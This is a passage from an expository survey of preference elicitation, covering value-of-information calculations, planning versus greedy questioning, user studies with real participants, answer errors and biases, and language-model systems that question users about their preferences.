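If the user likes outcome 2, they also like either 1 or 3. The gamble on 1 and 2 is worth 0.95 if they like 1 and 0.5 if they like 3, which averages 0.725. The safe option is still better at 0.75, so each question on its own has an EVOI of zero, and a myopic system takes the safe option without asking anything.

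Finding the right pair would raise the value to 0.95. The system can start by asking about outcome 2. If the answer is yes, asking about outcome 1 identifies the pair. If the answer is no, four pairs remain. Asking about outcome 4 then leaves two of them, whatever the answer, and a third question identifies the right one. The system needs two questions for two of the six pairs and three for the other four, an average of about 2.7. Subtracting 0.02 per question, or 0.053 on average, leaves a net value of 0.897.

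Getting a myopic system to ask the first question would fix most, but not all, of the problem. After a no about outcome 2, the system would ask about outcome 3, because a yes would identify the pair immediately. That question has an EVOI of 0.05, compared with zero for the question about outcome 4. But starting with outcome 3 takes 2.25 further questions on average, compared with two when starting with outcome 4.

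### Planning the whole sequence

Boutilier addressed this by treating the whole interview as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). The hidden state is the user's utility function. The system's actions are questions and final decisions, and its observations are the user's answers. Each question carries a penalty but doesn't change the hidden state, and a final decision ends the process.

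The value of having a belief P about the user's utility function is

V(P) = max { max over d of EU(d, P), max over q of [ −c(q) + γ × Σ Pr(r given q, P) × V(P_r) ] }

The first part is the value of making the best decision d now. The second is the value of asking the best question q, which costs c(q). After an answer r, Bayes' rule updates P to P_r. The discount factor γ is 1, or slightly less if delay matters. A myopic system uses almost the same formula, but replaces V(P_r) with the value of making the best decision right after the answer, so it leaves out anything later questions could add.

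With error-free answers and no discounting, we can solve the ring example by working backwards:

| Pairs left | Value of continuing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.93 − 0.02 = 0.91 |
| 6 | ⅓ × 0.93 + ⅔ × 0.91 − 0.02 ≈ 0.897 |

The equation also determines when the system stops asking, which is when no question is worth more than the best decision. In the ring, asking is worthwhile as long as the penalty for each question is less than 0.075.

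Boutilier's version of the example also gave each answer a 3% chance of being wrong. Over two or three questions, the chance of at least one wrong answer is about 8%. The belief keeps some probability on the pairs that the answers seem to rule out, so the system can calculate whether a question is worth repeating.

### Why the equation is hard to solve

The ring is easy because only a few beliefs matter. In general, a belief is a probability distribution over every possible utility function. With seven outcomes and only ten possible utility levels for each, there are ten million utility functions, and a belief needs a probability for each one. The system would need V for every such belief. Real utilities are also continuous, as are the probabilities the system can use in a bound query.

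Boutilier therefore approximated the value of each type of question with a quadratic function, trained on randomly chosen beliefs before any user arrived. Most of the training took about 3.3 hours on a computer of the time for a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, and about 38 hours for one with 20 outcomes and 30 decisions. Once trained, the system took only a few hundredths of a second to choose a question.

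In the ring example, two sample runs reached the right gamble after two and three questions, where the myopic strategy asked none. But the two sides of the approximate value equation differed by about 0.025 on average, more than the 0.02 penalty for asking a question, and a system with errors that large can't reliably tell whether one more question is worthwhile. Boutilier reported that the system often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions, and in some runs kept asking about one outcome when it already knew enough to decide. The paper doesn't systematically compare planning with myopic questioning, so its main evidence for planning is the ring example, which he designed to make the myopic strategy fail.

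### Looking a few questions ahead

A system can avoid solving the equation for every belief by planning only from the belief it has now. In the ring, looking two questions ahead is enough for the system to start asking, because the first question and the best follow-up are together worth ⅓ × 0.20 + ⅔ × 0.05 = 0.10 and cost 0.04.

However, the number of possible sequences grows very quickly. With 15 options there are 105 pairs to compare, so looking three questions ahead means considering about 9 million sequences of questions and answers, and looking five ahead means about 400 billion. A fixed limit on how far to look ahead can also fail in the same way as a myopic strategy, if changing the decision takes one more answer than the limit allows.

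Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, chose questions using Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo. The system simulates many possible interviews from its current belief, runs more simulations for the first questions that have done well so far, and then asks the question with the best average result. It measures a question's result by how much that question and the ones after it are expected to reduce the variance of the system's belief.

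In simulated choices with 6 to 10 options, two to five criteria and up to eight comparison queries, this strategy left less uncertainty than six others, including some designed to look ahead. In most settings, its lead grew with the number of questions. But all three measures concern uncertainty about the user's preferences or ranking, so the results don't show how much better the user's final choice would be.

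### Training a policy in advance

Like Boutilier's method, *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster and colleagues, 2021) does the planning before the interview, but it does so by training a neural network to take the questions and answers so far and output the next question. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is practical because the expected information from each answer adds up to the expected information from the whole interview, so the network can learn from simulated interviews scored on their total. It never has to recalculate a belief while the user waits. Blau and colleagues (2022) turned the total into a reward for each question and used reinforcement learning, with a second network to estimate the information still to come.

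Kriz and colleagues trained a language model on the game Twenty Questions, rewarding it for the expected information from its questions. The trained model did better than methods that estimate each question's information during the game, and needed much less computation. They also tested rewards that counted information from later questions, and found that these can help when the model must first ask a question that reveals little by itself.

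A policy trained to gain information can get past the first question in the ring, because every answer there rules out some pairs. But it would ask the same questions if the safe option were worth 0.96, even though no answer could then improve the decision. Training on the value equation avoids this, because it rewards the final decision and penalizes each question.

### When greedy questioning is provably good

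Planning ahead is unnecessary if choosing the best next question each time comes close to the best plan. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) gives a condition that guarantees this. A score is *adaptive submodular* if the expected gain from any given question never rises as more answers come in. If that gain is also never negative, k questions chosen this way achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected score of the best plan with k questions.

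The best plan of k questions can't add more than k times the gain from the best question available now, because no question becomes more valuable later. Asking that question therefore closes, on average, at least 1/k of the remaining gap between the value gained so far and the best plan's value. After k questions, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap is left on average, which is always less than 1/e.

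EVOI doesn't meet this condition. In the ring, the question about outcome 1 is worth nothing at first, but 0.20 once the user has said they like outcome 2. Krause and Guestrin proved in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) that the value of information can fail to meet even the simpler, non-adaptive form of the condition when answers are independent given the hidden state. The two weak flight questions are an example.

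*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) includes a case that shows how badly judging questions one at a time can go. A shop has 1,024 products, one for each combination of ten yes-or-no features, and the user wants exactly one of them. The user has ticked some features on a form, but the system doesn't know whether a tick means "I want this" or "I don't want this". It can ask what a tick means, whether a particular feature has a tick, or whether the user wants a particular product.

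Neither learning what a tick means nor learning about one tick gives any information about the product by itself, so the myopic system goes through the products one by one. This takes about 512 questions on average, when eleven would be enough. Choosing questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the right product fails in the same way.

A method called EC² solves this by changing how questions are scored. It links every pair of possible utility functions that call for different decisions, and weights each link by the product of the two functions' probabilities. An answer cuts a link if it rules out either of the functions it joins. The system asks the question expected to cut the most weight, and stops when no links remain. In the shop, asking what a tick means cuts three-quarters of the weight, so the system no longer needs to go through the products one by one.

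The method also finds the best plan for the ring. The six pairs start with 15 links. If the answer about outcome 2 is no, six links remain. Asking about outcome 4 then leaves one link after either answer, while asking about outcome 3 leaves 2.25 on average, so the system asks about outcome 4, the choice that the myopic strategy missed.

EC² assumes that each utility function has one right decision, but several options may suit the same user. Someone looking for a horror film may be happy with any of a dozen. *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) extends the links from pairs to larger groups, so the system stops as soon as one option suits every utility function that is still possible. The more the sets of suitable options overlap, the larger the groups can become, which slows the calculation and weakens the guarantee.

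### What the guarantees are worth

Both methods come with a limit on the average cost of questioning relative to the best possible plan. The original limits relied on a theorem by Golovin and Krause, but in 2017 Nan and Saligrama found an error in its proof. Golovin and Krause replaced it with a weaker limit, which was also wrong. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) gives a case in which the greedy strategy costs at least 1.3 times as much as the best plan, although the revised theorem implied that the greedy strategy would be optimal there.

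A different proof does hold. Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, showed that when the score takes whole-number values and the target is Q, the greedy strategy's average cost is at most

4 × (1 + ln Q)

times that of the best plan. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The limit is too loose to be informative for small problems. If the system scores questions in the ring by how many wrong pairs they eliminate, Q is 5 and the limit is about 10.4 times the best plan, or 28 questions. Asking about all six outcomes would take only six questions, and the greedy strategy matches the best plan's 2.7. The limit is more useful for large problems because it grows slowly. With a million possibilities instead of six, it rises only from 10.4 to about 59 times the best plan, and it rules out failures like the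 one in the shop, where the ratio keeps growing with the number of products.

### How often planning matters

Much of the evidence comes from *active feature acquisition*, in which a system pays for facts about a case, such as medical test results, before making a prediction. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (2025) reports that a common one-step rule often performs well. According to *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (2026), one-step rules can be close to optimal when the facts contribute mostly separately to the prediction, when the best next step hardly depends on later results, or when the facts cost nearly the same. Planning several steps ahead does better on datasets that researchers built around facts that are useful only in combination.

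For preference questions, it is still not known whether planning ahead beats greedily choosing one question at a time. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) treats the task as a POMDP but looks only one step ahead, and it lists whether planning would do better over a short interview as an open empirical question.

A system can at least check for the worst failure with little computation. When every question has an EVOI below its cost, it can calculate the value of perfect information before it stops. In the ring that value is 0.20, enough to cover the cost of ten questions, so the system has reason to look further ahead or switch to a score like EC²'s even though every question has an EVOI of zero.

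## How well do these methods work with real people?

Most of the experiments so far used simulated users, who had fixed utility functions and usually made no mistakes. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, point out that researchers have tested few of these methods on real users. One obstacle is that researchers can't look up a real person's best option, as they can with a simulated user.

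### Students looking for apartments

*Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2010) reports a study with 40 people. UTPREF helps students find rental accommodation. It keeps a GAI model of each user's preferences, asks comparison queries and questions about gambles, and recommends the apartment with the smallest max regret.

The catalogue had only 100 apartments, so the participants could also state their preferences over all of them. According to Johnston and colleagues, the participants then compared the apartments that ranked highest in the full listing with the ones UTPREF rated highly. This tested UTPREF against each person's own judgment after seeing every apartment.

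According to Boutilier's 2009 lecture, the system reached near-optimal choices and took users much less time and effort than searching the small database themselves. Users found minimax regret comprehensible and "reasonably intuitive", accepted some types of question more readily than others, and were very satisfied overall. The lecture gives no figures for these results, so "near-optimal" could mean the second-best apartment or the tenth. Still, people without such a system have to search by hand, which gets harder as the catalogue grows.

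Boutilier also concluded from the study that additive utilities were not realistic, but that the precautions for eliciting GAI models "soundly" were "overkill". These precautions include fixing the values of related attributes in each question, such as the arrival time in a question about flight length and cabin class. Simpler questions seem to have been good enough for choosing an apartment, perhaps because people fill in the missing details sensibly. But the study used one catalogue and 40 people, and the precautions matter more when an interaction between attributes decides between the top two options.

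### Ten chosen questions against ten random ones

Johnston and colleagues found a way to compare two methods without knowing anyone's utility function. They asked people to choose among 25 policies for allocating critical-care beds to COVID-19 patients. The researchers had simulated each policy's effects with British data from 2020. Participants saw 14 figures for each policy: the life-years saved, the overall survival rate, and the chances of surviving and of getting a bed in each of six age groups.

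Each participant answered ten comparison queries chosen by a robust method and ten chosen at random, with three short puzzles between the two sets to clear their minds. About half started with the random queries. The robust method, from *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020), picks the query that leaves the highest guaranteed utility after its least helpful answer. The system then used maximin to recommend one policy based on each set of ten answers, and in the last question participants chose which of the two policies they preferred.

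The researchers recruited 250 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept 193 after removing careless responses. Of the 155 who preferred one of the two recommendations, 94 (61%) chose the one based on the robust questions and 61 (39%) chose the one based on the random questions. The paper's headline advantage of 21% is the difference between these shares. The other 38 people were indifferent, in some cases because both sets of answers had led to the same policy.

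Choosing questions carefully therefore helped real users, but random questions still did better about two times in five. Random questions had been the next best method in the earlier simulations, so they were not an especially weak baseline.

The questionnaire took 6.5 minutes on average, or less than 19 seconds per comparison. For a traveller who values their time at $40 an hour, each question would cost about 20 cents, far less than the $44 that one question about the flights was worth. But the participants had nothing at stake, and few people can weigh 28 figures in 19 seconds. Someone choosing a policy for a real hospital would probably take much longer.

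Johnston and colleagues also found that 128 of the 193 people answered the robust questions with a sequence nobody else gave, and took this as evidence that preferences differed. Some of the variety could be noise. If all the participants had the same preferences but had a one-in-ten chance of answering each question wrongly, only about 35% would answer ten questions correctly, and the rest would give many different sequences.

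Market researchers have run larger tests. Johnston and colleagues list studies of polyhedral methods, including one with 330 people choosing laptop bags and another with 2,255 wine consumers. In the laptop bag study, the researchers checked the estimated utilities against people's answers to extra random questions and the bag each person picked from a set of five. The last check is closest to what a recommendation system has to do.

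### What one wrong answer does

Suppose a traveller in a hurry, with utility function u2, means to choose flight B over A but clicks on A. The system removes u2 from the feasible set, leaving only u1. It books A, the best flight under u1, and reports a max regret of zero, but the traveller has lost $650 − $350 = $300. The max regret is correct for the remaining set, which no longer contains the traveller's utility function.

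An efficient system won't detect a wrong answer. The current solution strategy asks only questions whose answers can't be inferred from what is already known, so either answer fits some utility function that is still possible. The answers therefore never contradict each other, however many are wrong, and only a redundant question could reveal an error.

The more questions a system asks, the more likely the user is to answer at least one wrongly. A user who makes one mistake in a hundred answers has a 55% chance of making at least one in the 80 questions that the large car-rental problem took. Escamocher and colleagues measured the harm done by wrong answers by simulating users who gave them 10% of the time. The system chose among 1,000 options using minimax regret and picked its questions with the current solution strategy.

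| Criteria | Average number of questions | Chance of no mistake in that many answers | How often it found the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 | 62% | 60% |
| 4 | 7.8 | 44% | 34% |
| 5 | 11.9 | 28% | 34% |
| 6 | 16.7 | 17% | 28% |

The third column is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of questions. The last column roughly follows it, so the method seems to find the best option about as often as the user answers every question correctly. With 1,000 options, a user who misses the best one may still get one nearly as good, but these figures don't measure how much utility the simulated users lost.

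### Allowing for mistakes

A system that uses a prior with an error rate, as in the first section, never completely rules out the user's real utility function, but it needs a reasonable prior to start from. In *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026) get one for rental housing by having a language model interview the user.

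Knowing how often people answer wrongly also lets us calculate what it is worth to confirm an answer. With a probability of 0.6 on u1, a reliable answer to "A or B?" was worth $80. If people answer wrongly 10% of the time, it is worth only $56. The system can then check the answer by asking "A or C?", which also separates u1 from u2. This second question is worth about $6 if the first answer was A and about $9 if it was B. If the two answers conflict, the probability of u1 returns to 0.6 and the system books C, the compromise. So confirmation is worthwhile here only if the traveller values the effort of answering at less than a few dollars.

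Viappiani and Boutilier consider two models of how people make mistakes. In the *constant* model, every answer has the same chance of being wrong. In the *logistic* model, mistakes are more likely when the options are close in value. For two options, the probability that the user picks x over y is

1 / (1 + e^(−γ × [u(x) − u(y)]))

where a larger γ means a more reliable user. Suppose γ is such that people correctly choose an option worth $100 more 90% of the time. A traveller with u2 then makes these choices:

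| Question | Difference in value | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| B or C? | $50 | 75% |
| C or A? | $250 | 99.6% |
| B or A? | $300 | 99.9% |

If this model is right, most mistakes cost little, and asking a traveller to confirm a choice between A and B is a waste of time. If people instead click on the wrong flight because they aren't paying attention, the $300 mistake is as likely as the $50 one. A system designer needs to know which kind of mistake users make, and can't learn that from simulated users.

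A system without a prior can loosen the constraints instead. In the method of Vayanos and colleagues, an answer of "A" to "C or A?" no longer means that u(A) is at least u(C). It means that

u(A) − u(C) ≥ −ε

where ε is the size of the user's mistake on that question. The mistakes on all the questions together can add up to at most a fixed total, Γ.

In the version of the flight example where an hour is worth between $20 and $70, an answer of "A" originally meant that an hour was worth at most $34.29. If Γ is $60, the same answer means that an hour could be worth up to $42.86. The system still books A, but it now reports a max regret of $60 instead of zero. This protects a traveller who misjudges a close choice, but not one who values an hour at $70 and clicks on A by accident, because that mistake costs $250 and Γ allows for only $60.

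An alternative, which Vayanos and colleagues attribute to Bertsimas and O'Hair, limits the number of wrong answers instead of their size. If the system allows for one wrong answer, the accidental click can't exclude u2. But every other utility function that conflicts with only one answer also stays in the set, so the system needs more questions to reach the same guarantee. Vayanos and colleagues consider their approach less conservative because it leaves out very unlikely errors.

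Escamocher and colleagues draw several thousand possible sets of weights at random and count how many of the user's answers each set contradicts. The system keeps the sets whose count is within two of the lowest, and stops asking questions when the same option is best under all of them.

If u1 and u2 are the only possibilities, the system keeps asking "A or B?" until one function has three more contradictions than the other. With a 10% error rate, this takes 3.7 questions on average instead of one, and reduces the chance of choosing the wrong function from 10% to about 0.14%. The calculation assumes that each answer is independent of the earlier ones. A real traveller would remember the previous answer and probably repeat it even if it was a mistake, so the system should vary the question.

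In the simulations with 1,000 options and 10% errors, the methods compared as follows. Each range covers problems with three to six criteria.

| Method | Questions with 3 criteria | Questions with 6 criteria | Found the best option | Seconds to choose a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 4.6 | 16.7 | 28% to 60% | 3.4 to 4.1 |
| Prior with an error rate | 12.1 | 35.9 | 97% to 100% | 2.6 to 5.5 |
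| Counting contradictions, fast version | 10.7 | 35.9 | 97% to 100% | 0.04 |
| Counting contradictions, slower version | 11.6 | 28.4 | 99% to 100% | 0.3 to 4.8 |

On problems with three to six criteria, the error-tolerant method required 1.7 to 2.8 times as many questions as minimax regret. The extra questions seem worthwhile, since minimax regret missed the best option in 40% to 72% of cases. With four criteria and a larger sample of weights, the fast version of the error-tolerant method still found the best option in every test at an error rate of 15%, and in 88% of tests at 25%.

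These repairs are harder to apply to problems like the car-rental one, which has 61 billion configurations. Escamocher and colleagues assume that the system has a list of all the options. *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces* (2017) argues that regret-based methods rely on perfectly rational answers, and that methods that use a prior do not scale to products with so many combinations.

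### Mistakes that do not average out

An error rate describes answers that vary randomly around a fixed preference. But some answers are misleading in the same direction every time, so repeating the question doesn't help.

*Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (2011) gives the example of a woman who wants unfurnished housing and doesn't mind what type. The system first asks whether she prefers a room, a studio or an apartment. She may answer "apartment" because apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished. If the system takes her answer literally, it will mark down an unfurnished studio that would have suited her well. Asking her to confirm the answer would only make the system more confident in its mistake, because she would say the same thing again.

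One remedy is *example-critiquing*, in which the system shows a few options and the user says what is wrong with them. She can say "unfurnished" as soon as she sees a furnished room. The system has to keep applying her earlier criticisms. Otherwise it may replace a furnished room with an expensive unfurnished apartment, and then go back to something cheap and furnished when she objects to the price.

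The wording of a question can also change the answer. Boutilier listed framing, anchoring and endowment effects among the drawbacks of standard questions. Flight C costs $240 more than A and is seven hours faster. A traveller might refuse to pay $240 more to save seven hours, but also refuse to spend seven more hours travelling to save $240. The first refusal implies that an hour is worth less than $34.29 to the traveller, and the second implies that it is worth more. No utility function fits both answers, and a system that asks only one of the questions will book A if it asks the first and C if it asks the second.

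*Anchoring* is the tendency of people's answers to shift toward a number they have just heard or read. Suppose a traveller would have valued an hour at $30 without prompting, but says $40 after the system asks, "Would you pay $45 to save an hour?" Flight A is better by $30 if an hour is worth $30, but flight C is better by $40 if an hour is worth $40. Anchoring is especially a problem for bound queries, because each one mentions a number.

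The type of question can change which option a person appears to prefer. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second bet. A system that asks for choices and a system that asks for prices could therefore learn opposite preferences from the same person.

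Such findings led many psychologists to conclude that people often construct their preferences while deciding, instead of looking up values they already have. Viappiani and Boutilier accept that this happens with at least some preferences, and call the assumption of a true utility function a "methodological convenience". They add that recommendation systems have an important role in helping users discover and construct preferences, but still have to find out what those preferences are once they exist.

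That is a fair defence of asking questions, but it weakens the guarantee. If the questions help create the traveller's preferences, two sequences of questions could lead the same traveller to different flights, each with a reported max regret of zero. The guarantee would then hold only for the preferences the traveller formed while answering one particular sequence.

### Which questions people can answer

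Comparison queries avoid some of these problems because they don't ask for numbers. In *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* (2012), Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues warn that the numbers in most preference models may not match the way people think about what they want. Vayanos and colleagues note that people make fewer errors when asked which of two options they prefer than when asked how much they prefer it.

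People are also usually willing to pick one of the two options. Johnston and colleagues let participants say they were indifferent, but participants chose this for only 9% of the questions, and more than half never did. Some of their choices may have been guesses, because picking an option quickly doesn't require a firm preference.

Surveys usually stop at around ten questions to avoid tiring people, according to Vayanos and colleagues. Of the methods in the table above, only minimax regret with three or four criteria needed fewer than ten, and it could not handle errors. For most everyday choices, a system therefore has to stop before it can offer a firm guarantee, or use data from other customers so that it can ask fewer questions.

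### Procurement, housing and kidneys

Longer questioning makes more sense when an organisation is making a large decision. *Eliciting Bid Taker Non-price Preferences in (Combinatorial) Auctions* (Boutilier, Sandholm and Shields, 2004) studies buyers who care about factors besides cost, such as the number of winning suppliers or the delivery date. Shields worked at CombineNet, a company that ran procurement auctions.

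Suppose a buyer can get everything for $10 million from 12 suppliers or for $10.3 million from five. The system only has to ask whether dealing with seven fewer suppliers is worth $300,000, so the buyer doesn't have to put a price on every possible number of suppliers. With that much money at stake, even an hour of questions would be worthwhile.

Public agencies face harder trade-offs. Vayanos and colleagues studied housing for homeless people in Los Angeles, where more than 66,000 people were homeless on any given night and only 22,769 housing units had become available over the previous year. Black people who received help returned to homelessness at almost twice the rate of white people who did. Officials at the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority agreed that the existing system for matching people to housing was inadequate. They could choose between two policies but found it very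 difficult to spell out all their preferences.

The researchers used historical data to generate candidate policies that differed in fairness, efficiency and how easy they were to understand, and showed how comparisons between them could lead to a recommendation. They didn't deploy the recommended policy, so the demonstration doesn't show whether officials would have accepted it or whether it would have worked better. The method also uses the preferences of the agency's leaders, not those of the homeless people the policy would affect.

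Kidneys for transplant are also scarce. In 2019, about 95,000 people in the United States were on the waiting list and 23,401 received transplants. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) tested whether people give the same answers over time when asked who should receive a kidney. Participants chose between two patients in each comparison and saw some comparisons repeatedly over ten sessions. The researchers changed the order of the patients and their features, so that someone who always picked the patient on the left would not look consistent. They included cases on which more than 90% of people agreed and cases on which fewer than 75% did.

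People did not always answer the repeated questions the same way. Models fitted to the same person's answers in different sessions also made significantly different predictions, which suggests that people may change how they decide, and not just make occasional mistakes. Including an error rate would not correct for that, because it assumes one set of preferences lies behind all the answers. An agency that questioned its leaders only once could adopt a policy the same people would have rejected in another session.

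## What changes when people are questioned in ordinary language?

The systems described so far use a few fixed forms of question to ask about attributes that a designer chose in advance. A traveller whose mother can't walk far between gates has no way to say so unless the designer included walking distance. With a large language model, users can describe whatever matters to them in their own words. The model's training data also gives it expectations about people, which can serve as a prior when a company has no records of earlier customers.

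Answers in ordinary language are harder for the system to interpret. It can translate "B" in reply to "A or B?" directly into a constraint on utilities, but it can't do the same with "I'd rather not lose the whole day."

### From transcripts to probabilities

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 question people for five minutes about one of three topics: which articles they like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some of the 388 participants wrote a paragraph of instructions instead. GPT-4 then used the transcript or the instructions to predict how the same person would judge new cases. Its predictions were better after it asked yes-or-no questions than with written instructions on all three topics, although the study was too small to confirm this for the question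 about stealing bread. People generally found answering questions less demanding than writing instructions.

The transcript was the only record of what GPT-4 had learned. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) instead used a separate statistical model to track the user's preferences. GPT-4 listed ten features of news articles that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranked them by likely importance to set the model's prior. The statistical model chose each comparison query by its expected *information gain*, the average reduction in uncertainty about the user's weights on these features, and GPT-4 put the query into words. With about 40 people in each condition, this combination predicted choices between real articles better than GPT-4 alone. The statistical model also predicted choices better than GPT-4 when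 both used the same answers.

Handa and colleagues also had people rank the ten features directly. Those rankings predicted their choices poorly, presumably because a ranking doesn't show how much each feature matters. The list of features was fixed during the conversation, so if a user brought up an eleventh consideration, it could not be added.

*Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) describes PEBOL, a system that estimates how much a user likes each item by comparing the user's answers with the items' written descriptions, so it needs no list of features. The test used 100 simulated users, each of whom liked one of 100 items, and allowed ten yes-or-no questions. The score was 1 divided by that item's place in the final top ten, or zero if it was missing. PEBOL averaged 0.27 for restaurants,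 against 0.17 for the better of two language models working alone. The gap was smaller for films (0.18 against 0.15) and recipes (0.17 against 0.16). Both of those language models are long superseded, and one of them, GPT-3.5, sometimes asked the same question twice in a row.

Most work since 2025 keeps an explicit record of beliefs but has the language model supply more of it, including descriptions of possible users and the probability of each answer.

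### One reply about a flight

Suppose a traveller writes, "Find me a flight to my sister's wedding. I don't want to spend a fortune." The system can book any of the same three flights as before. A is cheap and slow, B is fast and expensive, and C is in between.

The language model first lists what might matter: the fare, the journey time, arriving before the ceremony, and space for formal clothes. All three flights land the day before and include a suitcase, so only the fare and journey time can affect the choice.

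Next, the model describes some travellers who might have written this message and gives each a weight. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used five such descriptions in one of their tests, but this example needs only two. A traveller with time to spare (u1) has a weight of 0.6, and one in a hurry (u2) has a weight of 0.4. With these weights, C is the best booking, worth $420 on average.

The system then considers what to ask. "Who else is going?" would be friendly, but the answer wouldn't change the booking. The answer to "How do you feel about a long journey?" could, so the system asks that. The traveller replies, "I've got the day off, but I'd hate to spend all of it travelling."

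To use this reply, the model estimates how likely each traveller would be to say something like it. Suppose it puts this at 10% for u1 and 40% for u2. Bayes' rule lowers the probability of u1 to

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4) ≈ 0.27

Flight B is now worth $527 on average, C $518 and A $364, so the system switches from C to B.

The switch depends on the model's estimate that a hurried traveller is four times as likely to give that reply. If the ratio were only two, the system would keep C; the threshold is three. The sentence alone is not enough to determine whether the right ratio is two or four. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that the raw probabilities a language model gives to text also depend on irrelevant details such as typos and length, so they have the model rate how well each description fits the conversation.

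A system could instead treat the reply as a firm constraint, rule out u1, book B, and report a max regret of zero. If the traveller really has u1, that costs them $200. People's general statements are often too loose to treat as firm constraints. One participant in the 2023 study wrote that email addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". A system that treats the reply as probabilistic evidence can still calculate that a reliable answer to "A or B?" would be worth about $55, which is a reason to ask.

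PEBOL instead turns each answer into likes and dislikes for every option. Suppose it asks, "Do you want a short journey?" and the traveller says yes. A small language model scores how strongly each flight's description implies "short journey", say 0.95 for B, 0.7 for C and 0.05 for A. Each flight starts with one imaginary "like" and one imaginary "dislike". PEBOL adds the score to the likes and one minus the score to the dislikes, then estimates the flight's utility as the share of likes. The estimates are 1.95/3 = 0.65 for B, 0.57 for C and 0.35 for A.

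Now suppose the traveller also says yes to "Do you want a cheap ticket?", on which B scores 0.1, C scores 0.4 and A scores 0.95. The estimates become 0.51 for B, 0.53 for C and 0.50 for A, so C ranks first. But each yes has the same weight, so if a traveller who would pay $20 to save an hour and one who would pay $70 both say yes to both questions, the system would rank the flights identically for them. The method therefore seems better suited to finding a film someone will like than to trading money against time.

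In *LILO* (2025), a language model turns free-form comments into comparisons, which a statistical model uses to update its estimate of the user's utility. The traveller's reply might become "prefers C to A". The comparison includes the fares, so it carries information about the trade-off.

### Does the model ask about what could change the choice?

Without further guidance, language models often ask poor questions. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), developers train models mainly to answer, not to judge when clarification is necessary, and the models default to generic, safe questions.

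*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) has the model propose a set of possibilities and several candidate questions, then calculates each question's expected information gain. This measure accounts for the fact that an answer can be unpredictable without being informative. For example, someone's favourite ice cream is hard to guess but reveals nothing about their taste in films. A system trying to learn that taste might still ask about ice cream if it looked for the least predictable answer, even though the question's expected information gain is zero.

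They tested the method on the game Twenty Questions, with 100 targets in each category. The table shows how often GPT-4o, which has since been superseded, identified the target. The last column gives the results when the system did not check its list of possibilities against earlier answers.

| Category | Model simply told to ask | Questions that split the possibilities evenly | Highest information gain | Highest information gain, no checking |
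|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 45% | 83% | 93% | 25% |
| Celebrities | 45% | 63% | 86% | 52% |
| Things | 34% | 40% | 64% | 19% |

The system also asked 200 simulated users five multiple-choice questions each about films and then recommended ten films. The users rated these recommendations higher than those from a model simply told to ask questions, but the advantage was smaller than in the game.

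Information gain still doesn't measure relevance to a decision. A question about silent films could reveal a lot about someone's taste even if the catalogue has none. EVOI avoids this problem. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two approaches on questions with several possible meanings. With GPT-5.4-mini, two methods based on uncertainty came close to the EVOI method's accuracy but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Some of that difference may come from when the methods stopped asking rather than which questions they chose.

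### Does it stop at the right time?

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, measured how often a model asks for clarification when it needs to and when it doesn't. Their main task was answering questions about financial tables, where a request for "the operating loss" is ambiguous if the table covers two years. All the rows below are for Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, with GPT-4o playing the user. The last column shows how closely the wording of the final answers matched that of the correct answers.

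| Method | Asked when the request was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer at once | 0% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Always ask first | 100% | 100% | 0.18 |
| Let the model choose | 33% | 41% | 0.48 |
| Train on example conversations | 0% | 0% | 0.58 |
| Train with rewards for asking well | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |

When the model decided whether to ask a question, it asked more often about clear requests than ambiguous ones. The training in the last row rewarded each question by how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer. It also added a bonus for asking about ambiguous requests and a penalty for asking about clear ones.

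That is a large improvement, but only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 100 requests, the trained model would ask for clarification on about 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones, so most of its questions would still be unnecessary. The bonus also doesn't depend on the stakes, so a model trained this way would be as ready to interrupt someone over a $5 purchase as over a $5,000 one.

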